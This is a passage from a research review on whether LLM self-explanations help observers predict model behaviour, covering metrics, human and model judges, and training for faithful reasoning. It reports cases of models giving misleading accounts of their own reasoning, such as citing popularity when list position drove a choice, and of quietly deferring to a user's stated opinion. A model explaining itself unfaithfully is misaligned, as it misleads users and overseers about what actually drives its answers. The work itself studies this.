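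Writing altered questions by hand is also slow, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each explanation and generated related questions. There were ten for each factual question and six for each item in a second task, which was to choose which of two replies people had preferred. The questions from GPT-3.5 were about 68% more varied than those from Polyjuice, a program that edits the original question without considering the explanation. The table shows the precision of the explanations.

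| Explanation | Yes-or-no factual questions | Choosing the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

With two possible answers, a precision of 80% becomes 0.6 after the usual correction for guessing. Chain-of-thought reasoning had no clear advantage. The columns are hard to compare because people made the predictions for the factual questions and GPT-4 made them for the preferred replies.

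To check the measure, the researchers made each model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can at least distinguish ordinary explanations from very bad ones.

### Summaries and medical advice

No observer can predict a summary word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small units of information and checked whether these appeared in the model's new output. A model might explain, for example, that a news summary should include the key event, its causes and a quotation. The explanation applies to another article only if the article contains all three, and then

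precision = units that appear in the new summary / all units in the explanation

If the new summary includes the key event and its causes but no quotation, precision is 2/3. For medical advice, the researchers checked the patient's details against the altered question and the suggested actions against the new advice.

Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 for chain-of-thought explanations of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 0.89 for post-hoc ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.59 for medical advice. Generality was also higher for summaries, at about 0.5 compared with 0.2 to 0.26. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that explanations describe a model's behaviour better on tasks that depend on skill, such as picking out what matters in an article, than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

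The gap in generality comes partly from the instructions. Models were told to keep their explanations of summaries abstract, under threat of a heavy penalty for being specific, but in the medical task they were asked for important details of the patient's question. The medical results also suffered from errors in the procedure. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of its 90 altered medical questions contained every detail they needed. These errors probably don't account for all of the low precision, because precision was 1.00 when the model wrote its new output with the original explanation as a guide.

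High precision may mean little for summaries, because almost any summary of a news article will include the key event, and a reader could predict that without an explanation. The formula also ignores anything extra in the output, so a model that copied the whole article would score perfectly. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help users predict summaries better, but they did not test how well observers predicted without an explanation.

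### Predicting with and without the explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* has the same gap. Its observers knew the model's original answer, and may have predicted many of the altered answers from that alone. A two-phase procedure, similar to the one Hase and Bansal used with people, measures what the explanation adds:

1. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's new answer.
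2. The observer sees the same material with the explanation, and predicts again.

The gain is the accuracy in the second phase minus the accuracy in the first. A negative gain means the explanation misled observers more often than it helped them.

Hong and Roth (2026) ran this procedure in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 student volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers altered each of 50 original questions in seven ways. Participants had to choose yes or no every time, even if they had no idea.

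| Alteration | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | The animal that might be a pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Substituted term | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed premise | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Question by GPT-3.5 | Free choice | 56% | 54% |
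| Question by GPT-4 | Free choice | 46% | 47% |
| Question by Llama 3.3 | Free choice | 58% | 58% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the gains as modest and uneven. If we treat the 700 predictions in each phase as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gain is about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the study doesn't clearly establish that accuracy improved.

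The instructions may have contributed to that confidence by wrongly telling participants that the explanation covered the model's reasoning about the altered question rather than the original one.

The type of alteration affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, so a tester could make the same model seem easy or hard to understand by choosing different questions. The 36% for changed premises is well below chance, which suggests that participants shared a wrong expectation about how GPT-4 handles such questions, one that the explanations did little to correct.

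Another risk of generating questions automatically is that a language model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers people can predict. For the free-choice questions, each language model was prompted to write a follow-up question that it could confidently answer as the explained model would, given only the original question and answer. This should favour questions that need no explanation, yet people predicted the answers little better than chance.

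### When the observer can already predict the answer

Explanations have little room to help if observers can already predict the model's answers well without them. When the altered question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that GPT-4 would answer the same way. They were usually right, and some wrote that the explanation only confirmed their guess. A gain of zero on such questions therefore doesn't show that an explanation is uninformative.

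One solution is to keep only questions on which the observer's own answer differs from the model's. Hase and Potts (2026) did this with generated questions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using language models as observers. An observer that just gives its own answers to these questions will always mispredict the model. As with test sets that contain many of an AI system's mistakes, the resulting accuracy doesn't reflect ordinary use.

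Hase and Potts also classify individual explanations. An explanation is actively helpful if the observer predicts correctly only with it, and actively harmful if the observer predicts correctly only without it. An average gain can hide both effects. If explanations help on 20 out of 100 questions and harm on 18, the gain is 2 percentage points, the same as if they had helped on two and harmed none.

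### Model observers in place of people

A full evaluation needs thousands of predictions, so most studies use language models as observers, often called simulators or judges. Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average, the stronger judge's by about 15, and people's by 2.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, and the study counted each refusal as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. The weaker judge's results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, on questions written by GPT-4, show the effect:

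| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, out of predictions made | 84.3% | 88.2% |

The 33-point gain came mostly from the judge guessing more often when it had the explanation. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have been 47.6 + 43.4 / 2 = 69.3% without the explanation and 80.7 + 8.6 / 2 = 85.0% with it, a gain of about 16 points. That is still much larger than the 1-point gain people made on GPT-4's questions.

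Whether a model can replace a human observer depends on the task. In several studies, the observer mainly judges what a text contains or implies, and models do this about as consistently as people. The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs of observers.

| Task | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring answers to factual questions (Chen and colleagues, GPT-4) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Inferring preferred replies (Chen and colleagues, GPT-4) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
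| Finding units in news summaries (Limpijankit and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Finding units in medical advice (Limpijankit and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.74 | 0.65 |

These figures support using a model as an annotator, but the support is weak for the preferred replies, where the model matched people who barely agreed with each other.

Hong and Roth's participants had a different task. They had to guess what another system would do, and the text often left the answer open. The judge matched their predictions only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. If the judge and the participants had each said yes half the time, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and 60% agreement would correspond to a kappa of just 0.2. A gain measured with a model judge is therefore weak evidence that people would gain too. Testers who want to make a claim about people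 should ask people at least a sample of the same questions, under the same rules for guessing.

### Highlighted text and written reasoning

The two-phase procedure measures only whether observers predict better, so it can compare very different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected an answer. They found these parts by altering the input, as LIME does, then put them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

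Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or replied that the passage did not contain the answer. The altered question was another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The observer, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the model's answer rather than just a yes or no. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
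|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence, with its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words were useless because they lacked context. Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of the quoted sentence, perhaps because it left out wording the observer could have used. Pointing out the most influential words as well as the sentence also made the explanation less useful, so more detail does not always help.

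The large advantage of chain-of-thought reasoning conflicts with the two earlier studies of yes-or-no questions, which found no advantage. In this study, the post-hoc prompt asked for a concise justification, while the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how much relevant information the text contains, not from whether the model wrote it before or after answering.

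One item shows how the reasoning could help. The altered question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. When shown the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. But because this fact is about the passage, it would help an observer predict any competent model.

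Hong and Roth tested this by giving the observer one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit carried over to other models, so only the remaining six points or so can be specific to Llama 3. An explanation from another model is a good comparison condition because it separates learning about the subject from learning about the system, much as asking separate questions about the controller and the plant does.

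### Training models to pass the test

If an observer's success measures the quality of an explanation, developers can also train models to increase that success. Hase and Potts rewarded models for chain-of-thought reasoning that let a simulator predict their answers to altered questions. When the simulator predicted incorrectly, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction was correct. They then trained the model towards the successful versions and away from the failed ones.

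In their main setting, the original question contained a planted cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. The altered question left the cue out, and the simulator had to predict whether the model's answer would change. Cues often have no effect, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would score well on accuracy. Hase and Potts instead took the share of changed answers that the simulator predicted correctly and the same share for unchanged answers, and used the geometric mean of the two, which is zero for a simulator that always predicts "no change".

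Training raised this measure by 35 points in the headline result, and by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On a set of logic problems, the simulator identified 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten their husband's doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. The model agreed both before and after training, but its reasoning stated only after training that it was deferring to the user's opinion and would otherwise have answered differently.

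The training helped much less on ordinary altered questions, where simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without its reasoning. A study that didn't test predictions without the reasoning would have credited the explanations. Training on planted cues did not carry over to ordinary altered questions, and it barely helped with cues that argued against an answer, such as a label marking one option as incorrect. The models may have learned a fairly narrow habit of admitting when a hint had persuaded them.

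In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried training on a wider range of behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

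Repeating each prompt matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model says yes 70% of the time, even a perfect observer will mispredict about 30% of its individual answers. Karvonen and colleagues avoided most of this noise by asking whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They scored "yes" as correct if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" as correct if it changed by 15 or less, and left out the cases in between.

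They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behaviour in the way the investigations had. Five simulators of varying ability then predicted the effects of edits from the original exchange, with or without the model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference to the simulators' accuracy. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

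A strong simulator can already work out a good deal from the exchange, so an explanation can help it less and hurt it more. The trained models gave confident, specific but often wrong accounts of which edits would change their behaviour. A partly correct account could help a weak simulator that had little idea of its own, but these accounts sometimes led a strong simulator to abandon a better prediction. The same explanation can therefore be judged good or bad depending on who reads it, which a study with a single observer would have missed. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with that of Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' explanations did help observers. That study covered classification decisions about data in tables, which may be easier to explain than odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

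Training worked better when the models only had to say yes or no to a proposed edit. On new investigations, both then predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it, an outside model much stronger than Qwen3-8B. In a separate comparison, another model trained on the same data predicted the target model's behaviour just as well as the target model did, so this ability was not self-knowledge in any special sense.

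Karvonen and colleagues also applied the test to three tools that read a model's internal activity while it processes text. Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with any of the tools than with the exchange alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other, which an observer needs to know to answer a what-if question. One tool's outputs included such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

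### Why a plausible explanation can lower accuracy

CHIVE found an example of a sensible reason that would mislead an observer. In one prompt, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. The model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the model chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when it came first in the list and in only 4 of 30 when it came last. An observer who believed the stated reason would have expected the same choice wherever the show appeared.

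People tend to judge an explanation by whether it would justify the answer, but to predict the model, they need to know what actually affected its answer. If a model chooses a show because of its position in a list but says it chose the show for its popularity, the false explanation is more convincing than the true one because popularity is a better reason. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the precision of explanations and how plausible people judged them to be (r = 0.012). Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. The comparison covered only four explanations of each answer, all from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so plausibility might still help to distinguish good explanations from very poor ones. But training models to write explanations that people like should not by itself make the models easier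 to predict.

A true detail can also mislead. In Hong and Roth's study with human participants, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, though the comparison did not determine its answer about them, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. As Xuan and colleagues found with other kinds of explanation, readers often infer more than an explanation supports.

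### One explanation at a time

These tests usually cover one explanation at a time. The observer reads it, predicts the answers to a few related questions with the explanation still in view, and moves on to an unrelated subject. The results therefore do not show that a person has learned how the system works over time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated each explanation independently, whereas in practice people question a system repeatedly and gradually form an understanding of it. Hong and Roth had volunteers read many of GPT-4's explanations, but do not report whether the volunteers' predictions improved over the course of the study.

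A generalisation test could measure learning over time by using a set of the model's decisions, such as 20 about loan applications, as the trained task. Scores might still be low because the model is inconsistent. The invented controller applies the same three rules to every case, so users have something definite to learn. GPT-4's explanation about Casablanca suggested a rule about pork, but its next answer broke that rule. If a model has no stable rule for a subject, even an attentive learner with accurate explanations will predict it badly, so a tester should check how consistently the model behaves before attributing low scores to the learner or the explanations.
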